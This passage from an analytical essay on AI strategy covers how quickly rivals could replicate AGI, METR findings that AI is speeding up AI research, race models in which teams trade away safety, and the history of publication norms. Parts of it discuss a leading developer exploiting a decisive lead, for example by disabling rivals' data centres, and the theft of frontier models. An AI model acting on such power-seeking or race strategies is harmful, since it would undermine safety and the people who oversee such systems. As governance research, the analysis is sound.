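where ln is the natural logarithm. The wait is about 2.1 years if efficiency triples every year and 1.3 years if it grows sixfold. Both figures assume that the improvements work on the leaked design. If the most useful ones stayed secret and the methods available to the competitor improved only twofold a year, it would have to wait 3.3 years.

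Cheaper chips shorten the wait. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* cites an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which is 1.41-fold growth a year. For a competitor that has a fixed yearly budget and can buy new chips, the combined gain is then about 4.2-fold or 8.5-fold a year, and the wait falls to 1.6 or 1.1 years.

A competitor could also train for longer. With a tenth of the chips, it could start at once and finish a three-month run in 30 months. If efficiency triples every year, it would finish sooner, in 22 months, by waiting 11 months and then training for 11. Waiting for the full tenfold improvement and then training for three months would take 28. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, the best plan takes about 17 months, compared with 18 for waiting for the full improvement, so training for longer saves less time.

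### Catching up with a leader that keeps moving

*Increased Compute Efficiency* (Pilz, Heim and Brown) distinguishes two effects of better efficiency. The "access effect" is that a given capability costs less over time, so more groups can reach it. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys more capability over time, so the groups with the largest budgets can reach new capabilities first. The paper adapts the distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to the amount of data a model needs.

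One illustration of how efficiency gains spread AI capabilities uses a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, all with fixed budgets. One improvement in efficiency lets the large developer reach a new capability. A second lets the company reach it, and a third lets the individual do so. By then the large developer has moved on to capabilities that neither of the others can afford. In one real case of this access effect, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

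The three waiting times above measure only the access effect. A competitor that reaches AGI two years late has matched the first AGI, but not whatever the first developer has built since. For some purposes that gap may not matter, because the competitor would still have a system that can do nearly any intellectual job, with the benefits and dangers that involves.

Followers catch up completely only if extra capability stops being useful. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the example of recognising handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and further gains made little difference. AGI is unlikely to be such a ceiling, since by definition it only has to match people. Pilz, Heim and Brown add that in competitive work such as financial trading, even a small advantage can bring most of the reward.

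Their basic model gives everyone the same improvements at the same time, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Leading companies also increase their budgets faster than others do. Secrecy and faster budget growth both widen the leader's advantage, but neither prevents others from eventually reaching a fixed level of capability.

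### How far behind is a few months?

A lag of a few months matters more when AI is improving faster. METR tracks this partly with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

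A developer that lags by some number of months is therefore behind in task length by a factor of 2^(lag ÷ doubling time). Epoch AI measured a lag of about four months for open-weight models in early 2026. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that lag is a factor of 2^(4 ÷ 3.6), or about 2.2. If progress became twice as fast, with a doubling every 1.8 months, the same lag would be a factor of about 4.7.

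| Lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2× | 4.7× |
| 6 months | 3.2× | 10× |
| 12 months | 10× | about 100× |

Increasing an AI's time horizon by the same factor doesn't always require the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is nearly regular, so this is a smaller problem for today's models than it was for earlier ones.

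A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's results give task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI has measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right, a four-month lag puts a follower at less of a disadvantage in practice than the table suggests.

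### How much faster is AI making research?

METR also estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

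Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. This may be because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

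The models still need people. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The models also lack judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

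### AI agents as copiers

Copying a known result may suit AI better than original research, because the copier can compare its numbers with the published ones. Early results were poor, however. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and Jiang, 2025) uses 19 tasks drawn from a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as fast as possible. In each task, an AI agent received the code for one record and had to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. The agents struggled even with detailed hints or pseudocode.

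More recent agents do better, but their success depends heavily on how much of the original researchers' material they receive. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce one main result from each of 100 papers from a leading 2025 machine learning conference. When the original researchers had released their code, data and weights, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. The best rate was 27% when the agents had to train the model themselves, and 15% when they also had to write the code. In an earlier effort, people reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original code, though these were different papers.

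The four agents ran on three open-weight models and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, so the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have done better. Many of the failures also look avoidable. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, and the most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper.

Better supervision seems to help agents replicate papers. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, had agents list every claim they needed to reproduce, keep records of their evidence and pass automatic checks before they could stop. The agents could not use the original code, but they completed all 12 attempts at four papers and matched all 158 listed results. However, the agents chose the results and the criteria for a match themselves. The papers date from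 2016 to 2023, so the models may also have seen related code in training.

Both experiments were far smaller than a frontier training run. *RECLAIM* allowed at most 96 hours on one H100, a high-end NVIDIA chip, or the equivalent on several. An agent that can repeat an experiment of that size might not help when a run on 100,000 chips becomes unstable. But much of the work of reconstructing a method consists of small experiments, and agents could run many of them.

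AI agents would help a competitor with only the news more than one with the full design. If agents halved the time needed to work out the method, the competitor with only the news would need 6–11 months instead of 8–17. The one with the full design would still need four or five months for training, post-training and testing, even if setup were instant. If progress were twice as fast as it is now, the three-month main training run alone would put a copier behind by a factor of 3.2 in task length. Better algorithms could shorten the run, but a leader with the same algorithms would also benefit.

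### Would the first developer's lead be decisive?

Some researchers expect the first developer to use its AI to improve its AI, and so pull ahead too fast for anyone to catch up. Epoch AI calls this a "wildcard" because frontier companies can run more of the best AIs on their own research than competitors can, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. Pilz, Heim and Brown raised the possibility in a 2023 footnote.

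METR's findings make this more plausible. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have tripled the pace of algorithmic progress. This assumes that training compute and better algorithms used to contribute equally, and that growth in compute hasn't accelerated. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

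In a simple model where researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of labour when compute is fixed. Doubling or tripling progress then takes four to nine times as much labour. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, Cotra guesses that it now takes about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12 times. Cotra compares a tenfold increase in labour to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

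The speed-up could then compound, as better AI does more research and produces still better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and nearly automates it by the end of that year. At that pace, a company with a six-month lead might have automated its research while its competitor still depends on people.

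Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but thinks a runaway acceleration is "far from inevitable". The doubling so far rules out the strictest view, that more labour is useless without more compute, but compute for experiments could still run short later. Some algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, which would make further progress depend on the supply of chips. Even without a runaway acceleration, Davidson expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast.

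Fast progress by the leader doesn't necessarily lengthen a rival's lag in months. If a rival follows exactly the same path six months behind, the gap in capability grows quickly when the leader automates its research, but six months later the rival automates its own research and speeds up too. The lead would be decisive only if the leader used those six months to do something the rival couldn't undo, such as disabling the rival's data centres or taking most of the world's supply of chips. Otherwise, the leader would soon face a second AGI.

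The lag itself could also grow. If the leader stopped selling its best models, rivals could no longer distill them or use them to help with research. The leader could also hide its success for months, so that competitors would start later. Both measures would hurt small competitors more than the other frontier developers, which have their own strong models and probably many of the same ideas.

Rivals with similar compute still seem more likely to follow within months than to be permanently defeated. They have followed that quickly after earlier advances in AI, and a decisive lead would require both a strong feedback loop and a leader that keeps its secrets while exploiting its advantage. But the past is a weaker guide if research accelerates much further, because nobody has tried to catch up with a competitor whose researchers work ten times as fast. Competitors with a tenth of the compute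 would probably be more than a year behind even if the design leaked.

Theft could quickly reverse a country's lead in AI. AI Frontiers argues that a country that stole an AI capable of automating research might overtake the country that developed it, if the thief could also build power plants and data centres faster than its rivals. It would have to steal the newest internal model, since a public one would only let it follow close behind.

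## Does publishing AI algorithms do more good or harm?

A developer that publishes a new training method lets more people build useful AI, but also gives up some of its lead. Bostrom (2017) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness about methods is mostly good in the short term but could become dangerous when AI approaches or passes human ability.

### The short-term case for openness

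Any number of companies can use the same algorithm, so sharing an existing method spreads its benefits at almost no cost. Bostrom expects the gains in medicine, transport and other fields to outweigh the harms for some time, so he favours almost any increase in openness in the near term.

The usual economic objection to publishing is that companies won't pay for research if competitors can copy the results for free. Bostrom takes this objection seriously when laws or customs push every company to publish, which he thinks could either speed up or slow down progress. He is more confident that progress speeds up when one developer chooses to be more open, because other companies' incentives stay largely the same.

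Companies also have selfish reasons to publish. Talented researchers want to build a reputation, so an employer that forbids publication finds it harder to hire them. Doing original research, even if the company publishes the results, gives it the skill to understand and use other people's discoveries, which economists call "absorptive capacity". The inventor of a method also has a head start while others implement it, and may own something that the method makes more valuable. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that invents a way to reach some of its own ore, and so profits even if rivals copy the technique. A company with huge data centres is in a similar position when it publishes a method that works best at large scale.

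### A closer race

If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in chips and data, and more of them will be close to the front. Bostrom worries that this would harm safety. Suppose a control mechanism takes six months to build, and nobody can start on it until the rest of the AI works. A developer with a year's lead can stop and build it, but one with a two-month lead would be overtaken if it stopped, possibly by someone less careful. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI is slower than the unsafe one. Since a competitor with equal compute might need only about six months to replicate AGI from a complete design, publishing the design could use up the time needed for safety work.

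*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of race mathematically. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

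Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team has to choose a safety level slightly more than Δ below s to win, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between teams. The second team does better by undercutting the leader's safety only when s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

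Teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, all choose µ/(en) instead, again up to a maximum of 1. The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
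| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because it lets teams see when cutting corners would benefit them. A team that knows it is weak tries to make up for it by taking fewer precautions, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to do the same. In the last row, however, where enmity is low and teams differ little in capability, knowing everyone's position is safer than knowing only one's own.

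The model covers what teams know about their rivals' capabilities, not their algorithms. But publishing algorithms would probably narrow the gap between teams' capabilities (a lower µ in the model) and let more teams compete. The second and third rows show that either change makes the race in the first row more dangerous.

Sharing might also make rivals less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust by sharing technologies and discoveries, and warn that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. In their model, when everyone's capabilities are known, the risk depends only on the number of teams and µ/e, the ratio of the spread in capability to enmity. If publication halved both the spread and the enmity, the risk in the first row would stay at 42%. Bostrom argues that developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to hurry.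 But nobody has measured how much publication reduces hostility, and a company can publish a lot and still try hard to win.

The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, because real teams don't know exactly how much speed they gain by giving up some safety. The conditions in the safest column are also hard to achieve. In 2013, AI researchers knew so little about how to build AGI that Armstrong and colleagues considered them effectively ignorant of their own capabilities. Companies that constantly test and sell their models know much more about theirs.

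### Attackers and defenders

Publication can also help people who want to misuse AI. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether a piece of knowledge is more useful to attackers or defenders.

Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have discovered its contents anyway or can't use them. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who these attackers are depends on what the researchers release. A new idea helps skilled groups most, code helps groups that couldn't have written it, and model weights help those that couldn't afford the training. Defenders gain if they learn something new, a good defence exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it.

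Software flaws usually meet the conditions under which publication helps defenders. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. Security researchers therefore tend to warn the software's maker first and publish later. Mechanical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. There may be no adequate defence against nuclear weapons, and a centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium without helping anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

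Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the lock problem, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can change the fact that people recognise each other by voice. A program that detects artificial voices might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and checking everyone's calls would mean surveillance and false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their conclusion covers only misuse and leaves out the benefits of publication to science and the economy.

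Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish a risky paper should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They reject the common defense that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Asking about the whole field avoids the problem of approving many small steps one at a time. But one group's restraint achieves little if the others don't follow it, as Szilard found when Joliot refused to stop publishing on fission.

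Their examples mostly concern applications such as fake text and voices. For a better pretraining method, the Goldilocks zone probably contains companies and governments with many chips but weaker research teams. Most criminals couldn't use the method, though they might later use an open-weight model that one of those companies trained with it. A method that improves a finished model with little compute is useful to much smaller groups. The misuse argument is therefore stronger for post-training methods and the race argument for pretraining methods.

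### The case against obscurity

Computer security researchers have long argued that hiding how a system works is a poor way to protect it. The idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals the design. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that AI developers should learn from this.

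Hall and colleagues accept that secrecy can make an attacker's job harder, but they object to relying on it because designers become overconfident and fewer people look for flaws. The American standards agency NIST instead chooses encryption methods through public competitions, in which anyone can try to break the candidates. Openness also exposed the weakness of "anonymised" data. Organisations had released census records and film-viewing histories believing that nobody could identify the people in them. After researchers published ways to do so, organisations became more careful, and researchers developed mathematical ways to measure the risk.

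These examples support letting outsiders test AI systems more than they support publishing training methods. Kerckhoffs wanted a cipher that would still protect its users when the enemy knew how it worked. The worry about publishing a training method is that someone will use it to build a dangerous model, and finding a flaw in the method wouldn't prevent that.

Hall and colleagues answer the misuse objection with the example of privacy tools such as encrypted messaging. Criminals use these tools, but so do journalists and dissidents, and most security researchers support publishing them. Hall and colleagues add that openness doesn't seem to have crippled the security industry, despite companies' warnings about trade secrets. But they admit that the parallel with AI is limited, and that computer security has no equivalent of the fear that AI could threaten human existence.

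They favour graded disclosure, in which researchers tell the people who can fix a problem first and the public later. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider releasing different information to different groups, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. They differ mostly on how far to rely on lessons from computer security. The answer depends on how often AI's dangers can be fixed once people know about them.

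### Does secrecy slow down the people who practise it?

In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), Arthur Kantrowitz, a Dartmouth engineering professor who had run a research laboratory, argues that secrecy weakens a country's own technology over time. He starts from Karl Popper's view that science advances by trying ideas and eliminating errors, and argues that secret projects do both badly. An inventor with an unusual idea usually has to win support outside the organisation first, which is difficult if the work is classified. Some mistakes are also "cherished" by powerful people whose money or prestige depends on them. Critics can attack such mistakes in journals when the science is open, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political battle, which the more powerful side wins.

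Kantrowitz thought this corruption takes time to spread, so a new organisation can keep secrets for a few years without much damage. That would explain why secrecy worked for the scientific organisations of the Second World War. He predicted the same people would have done much worse if they had inherited an old and corrupt system of secrecy.

Kantrowitz's best example is cryptography. The NSA objected to research by a handful of academic mathematicians because it might show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz pointed out that this assumed other governments' secret researchers would miss what a few open researchers could find. If they would, the NSA's own secret researchers might be missing things too. GCHQ's failure to think of digital signatures supports his argument, but IBM's 16-year lead in differential cryptanalysis shows that a secret group can also stay well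 ahead.

Kantrowitz offers little systematic evidence. Technology did develop fastest in relatively open countries, but those countries differed from others in many ways besides openness. Private companies also develop successful products in secret, including the strongest AI models. Secrecy can let mistakes persist, but markets may correct some of them, since customers soon notice when a model writes bad code.

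Bostrom observes that developers can more easily fool themselves about an AI's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on abilities. Outside criticism may therefore help safety work more than capability work. If so, Kantrowitz's argument is weak as a prediction that secretive AI companies will fall behind, but stronger as a warning that they will overlook dangers.

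### When sharing pays

Models of scientific competition show why academics share so readily. Suppose two laboratories are racing to make a discovery, and the first gets all the credit. If laboratory A makes such discoveries at a rate of 0.3 a year and laboratory B at 0.1, A's chance of being first is

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%

and the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 years. If sharing doubles both rates, A still has a 75% chance, but the wait falls to 1.25 years. Both laboratories get a faster result without changing who is likely to win.

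The result changes if sharing helps one side more than the other. If sharing raised both rates to 0.4, the wait would again be 1.25 years, but A's chance would fall to 50%. A would do better to keep its work secret, and B would then have little reason to share alone. A frontier developer with better methods than its rivals is in A's position. Safety research may be an exception, because if it doesn't affect who wins, rivals can share it without hurting their own chances.

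In a long project, academics can also earn credit for each stage they publish. They have a particularly strong reason to publish early if the first stages bring a lot of credit for little work. An AI company gets most of its reward at the end, when it has a product to sell.

In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) model the decision to open-source for companies or countries that care only about how far they are ahead of or behind their best rival. A developer that opens its work gains benefits such as outside bug fixes and easier recruitment, but each rival gains something too. The developer benefits overall if its own gain is greater than the resulting rise in the best rival's position.

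For example, suppose three developers have positions of 100, 90 and 60, and each would gain 5 by opening its work. If the last developer's release adds 2 to the leader's position and 8 to the second developer's, they move to 102 and 98. The last developer gains 5 while the leader, still its best rival, gains 2, so the last developer opens its work. If the leader's release adds 8 to the second developer's position, the leader gains less than its closest rival and stays closed. This fits Mladenovic and colleagues' conclusion that developers who are behind have more reason to be open.

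In the model, developers know all these gains in advance, and none of the gains are estimated from data. The model measures the benefit to society by total scientific progress. If all the gains are positive, every release adds to that total, so the leader's secrecy counts as bad for society. This measure leaves out the possibility that faster progress or a closer race makes a disaster more likely.

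### Power and outside scrutiny

If only one company knows how to build AGI, it could keep most of the benefits or gain power over everyone else. Bostrom agrees that openness makes this less likely. But if chips are scarce, publishing the algorithms gives more influence to the governments and companies that can afford the chips, though it can help small groups when ideas are scarce.

Bostrom illustrates the second possibility with a model he calls too simple to be realistic. In it, an AI requires three separate ideas, and each researcher has a 10% chance of finding any one of them within a certain time. A researcher working alone has a 0.1³, or 0.1%, chance of finding all three. A group of ten has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of finding each idea, and so a 28% chance of finding all three. If others have already published two of the ideas, the lone researcher's chance of completing the set rises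 to 10% and the group's to 65%, so the group's advantage falls from about 276-fold to 6.5-fold. Publication could therefore enable a small group to find the last idea and take control, which supporters of openness want to prevent.

Spreading AGI widely could make safety depend on the most reckless owner if advanced AI made it cheap to engineer a destructive microorganism and defence remained difficult. Bostrom therefore sees some value in a "singleton", a world order that can make decisions at the highest level and solve global coordination problems. A singleton need not be a dictatorship, since many people could share control of it. But a world with only one centre of power could be very hard to correct if the wrong people took control, so the danger of having many owners doesn't by itself justify trusting one secret project.

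Secrecy also makes it harder for citizens to challenge the people in charge. According to *Security Classification of Information*, officials often imply that everyone would agree with them if they knew the secret facts. Citizens then have to take the officials' word for it. The book warns that using secrecy to limit debate can damage a government's legitimacy, and gives the example of radioactive fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s. Similarly, an AI company that says a model is safe but hides the evidence is asking the public to take its word.

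The public can examine that evidence without seeing the whole training recipe. Bostrom considers openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else, and generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals and governance. He is less sure about openness about capabilities, which helps society prepare but may intensify a race. A company can also show confidential evidence to independent evaluators, as Anthropic did with METR, although the public must then rely on the evaluators' judgement.

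Some methods improve both safety and capability. Training on human preferences (RLHF), for example, makes a model easier to control and much more useful. A rule that safety research should be public and capability research secret would not have made clear whether to publish RLHF.

### When each side is right

The case for openness is strongest when a method would spread long before AI becomes dangerous. Bostrom suggests that a developer could publish at first and stop later, gaining the early benefits without making the final race to AGI closer. But a promise to share isn't convincing if the developer can withdraw it when AGI is near. Publishing first and stopping later is also less attractive now than in 2017, because AI already does a growing share of AI research and a method published today might be used in the first AGI.

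Publishing also makes sense when defenders can act on what they learn, or when it does little to help rivals catch up with the leading developers. A newly discovered flaw in a safety test usually meets both conditions, and a modest improvement that several other groups are about to find might too.

Secrecy is more useful for a complete working recipe, or for one missing idea that would let many groups build AGI. Even then, it improves safety only if rivals are unlikely to find the same thing soon and the developer is willing to spend the extra time on safety. If the developer uses that time to build a stronger model instead, secrecy preserves its lead without making anyone safer. Outsiders can judge which it is doing only if the developer is open about its plans and safety work.

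## What publication norms have been tried, and have they held?

AI researchers have tried several ways of limiting what they publish. Organisations have mostly kept to the limits they set on their own work, but attempts to make the whole field more careful have had little effect. The biggest drop in publication happened without any shared norm, when companies began competing to sell language models.

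### From full publication to silence

| Option | How it works | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Authors release the paper, code, data and weights | Authors and their employer |
| Delay | Authors finish the paper but hold it back for a time | Usually the employer |
| Staged release | The developer releases weaker versions first and watches for misuse | The developer |
| Omission | The paper gives results but leaves out details needed to reproduce them | Authors and their employer |
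| Review before publication | Reviewers consider possible harms and can ask for changes or refuse | Colleagues, a company committee or a conference |
| Sharing within a trusted group | Authors send results only to people who agree to keep them private | The group's members |
| Non-disclosure by default | Results stay inside unless someone makes a case for releasing them | The organisation's leaders |

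An organisation can combine these options, for example by reviewing a paper and then delaying it. Staged release suits finished models better than methods, because a developer can release a small model first and see what people do with it, while a method usually has no smaller version. Delay and omission work for methods, but only until someone else discovers the same method.

The default also matters because full publication requires someone to argue for keeping a result secret, while non-disclosure requires someone to argue for releasing it. Under non-disclosure, results that nobody gets round to discussing therefore stay secret.

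### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The company was worried about malicious uses such as fake news, so it released only a small version with the paper. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

OpenAI kept to its plan, but it had already published a description of the method. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. Another student, Connor Leahy, had also tried to copy GPT-2 and had planned to release the result. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff, but this made little difference once Gokaslan and Cohen had released their model.

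OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That doesn't show whether delaying GPT-2's release helped, since the model may never have been very dangerous. The delay kept a full-sized model from the public for about six months, but it didn't restrict knowledge of how to build one.

### Asking the whole field to review its papers

While the staged release was under way, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers about such limits (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities.

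Of the researchers surveyed, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, and only 20% agreed strongly. The survey described such review as a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing. Researchers who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to agree.

People can support discussing a paper but oppose withholding it. In one survey, 84% of respondents said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Answers from academia and industry did not differ significantly. Respondents were therefore least willing to withhold the algorithmic insight, which is often what a competent rival most needs. They answered in 2019, before language models became a large business, and may think differently now.

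The surveyed researchers also rated how much they trusted various institutions to shape AI, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, while researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73. A review system run by scientists would probably get more cooperation than one run by a defence department.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, required authors to describe the possible effects of their work on society and sent some papers to ethics advisers. According to Zhang and colleagues, it rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. The next year it replaced the required statement with a checklist. Rejection also has limited effect, because authors can put a paper online before the conference reviews it.

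The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, published six recommendations in 2021. It asked researchers to discuss possible harms in their papers, and research leaders to consider those harms early in a project and praise staff who pointed them out. It also asked conferences to set up a separate review for risky papers. Early review makes sense because by the time a paper is finished, its authors have spent months on it and many colleagues know the result. But laboratories faced no penalty for ignoring the recommendations.

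### MIRI's non-disclosure policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, went much further. Its *2018 update* (2018) announced that its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". The research aimed at "deconfusion", or learning to think clearly about basic questions that nobody yet knew how to state properly. MIRI feared that some of the answers would also help people build more powerful AI, and it wanted its researchers to be able to follow an idea without first working out whether it was safe to share.

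One objection to such policies is that talented people want to publish. MIRI still recruited. Its *2018 in review* (2019) reports three new research staff since its fundraiser the year before and predicts several more by the end of 2019. But these numbers are small, and people who join an organisation like MIRI already share its worries, so a large company might have more trouble recruiting.

As far as outsiders can tell, the policy held, but its benefits are unknown. MIRI's leaders announced in 2020 that the secret research had largely failed, and *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* describes a turn towards policy and outreach. The secrecy may have kept useful ideas from people building AI, or there may have been few such ideas to withhold. It may also have delayed the discovery that the research wasn't working, the harm Kantrowitz warned of.

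### How competition closed the papers

OpenAI's 2018 charter predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what the company published. It did publish less, but competition was at least as important a reason. The change is easy to see in its papers on GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023).

| | GPT-3 paper | GPT-4 report |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 175 billion | Not given |
| Dimensions | 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide | Not given |
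| Training text | 300 billion tokens, with the share from each source | Public and licensed data, with no amounts |
| Training compute | About 3.1 × 10^23 operations | Not given |
| Batch size and learning rate | Given | Not given |
| Method | Predicting the next token | Predicting the next token, then RLHF |

The GPT-4 report gives both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the details. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. The report still gave rivals some useful information. For example, it disclosed that OpenAI had accurately forecast GPT-4's final prediction error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, which would have helped a company decide whether to pay for a very large model.

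Google DeepMind became more restrictive later. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the Financial Times in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one of them said, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

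DeepMind's six-month embargo is long for an AI method, given that DeepSeek needed only a little over four months to match o1. If public methods become 3.5 times as efficient each year, they improve about 1.9-fold in six months, so a modest technique may have little value left when the paper appears. An embargo protects a company's lead while still letting its researchers take credit eventually, which may be why DeepMind chose it over a complete ban.

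Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Xiaomi have been more open about their methods, but their openness is selective. Alibaba did not release the weights of its large Qwen3-Max model in 2025. Chinese developers have not generally retreated from openness, but in the model by Mladenovic and colleagues, openness benefits developers most when they are behind, which is a reason to expect a retreat if a Chinese company takes the lead.

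### Why voluntary norms are fragile

A norm against publishing dangerous results can fail even if everybody supports it. Suppose ten groups have each discovered the same dangerous method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

When any one of ten groups can publish a method on its own, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. If the other nine disagree, that group is probably wrong. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. To bring the overall risk of a mistaken publication down to 10%, each group would have to be wrong only about 1% of the time.

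Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that each group give weight to what the others would decide, for example by following a majority vote. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 65%. Requiring two groups to agree before either publishes would cut that risk to 26%, and requiring a majority of six would cut it to about 0.015%. The reduction is smaller if the groups tend to make the same mistakes. If they always do, the risk is 10% with or without a vote.

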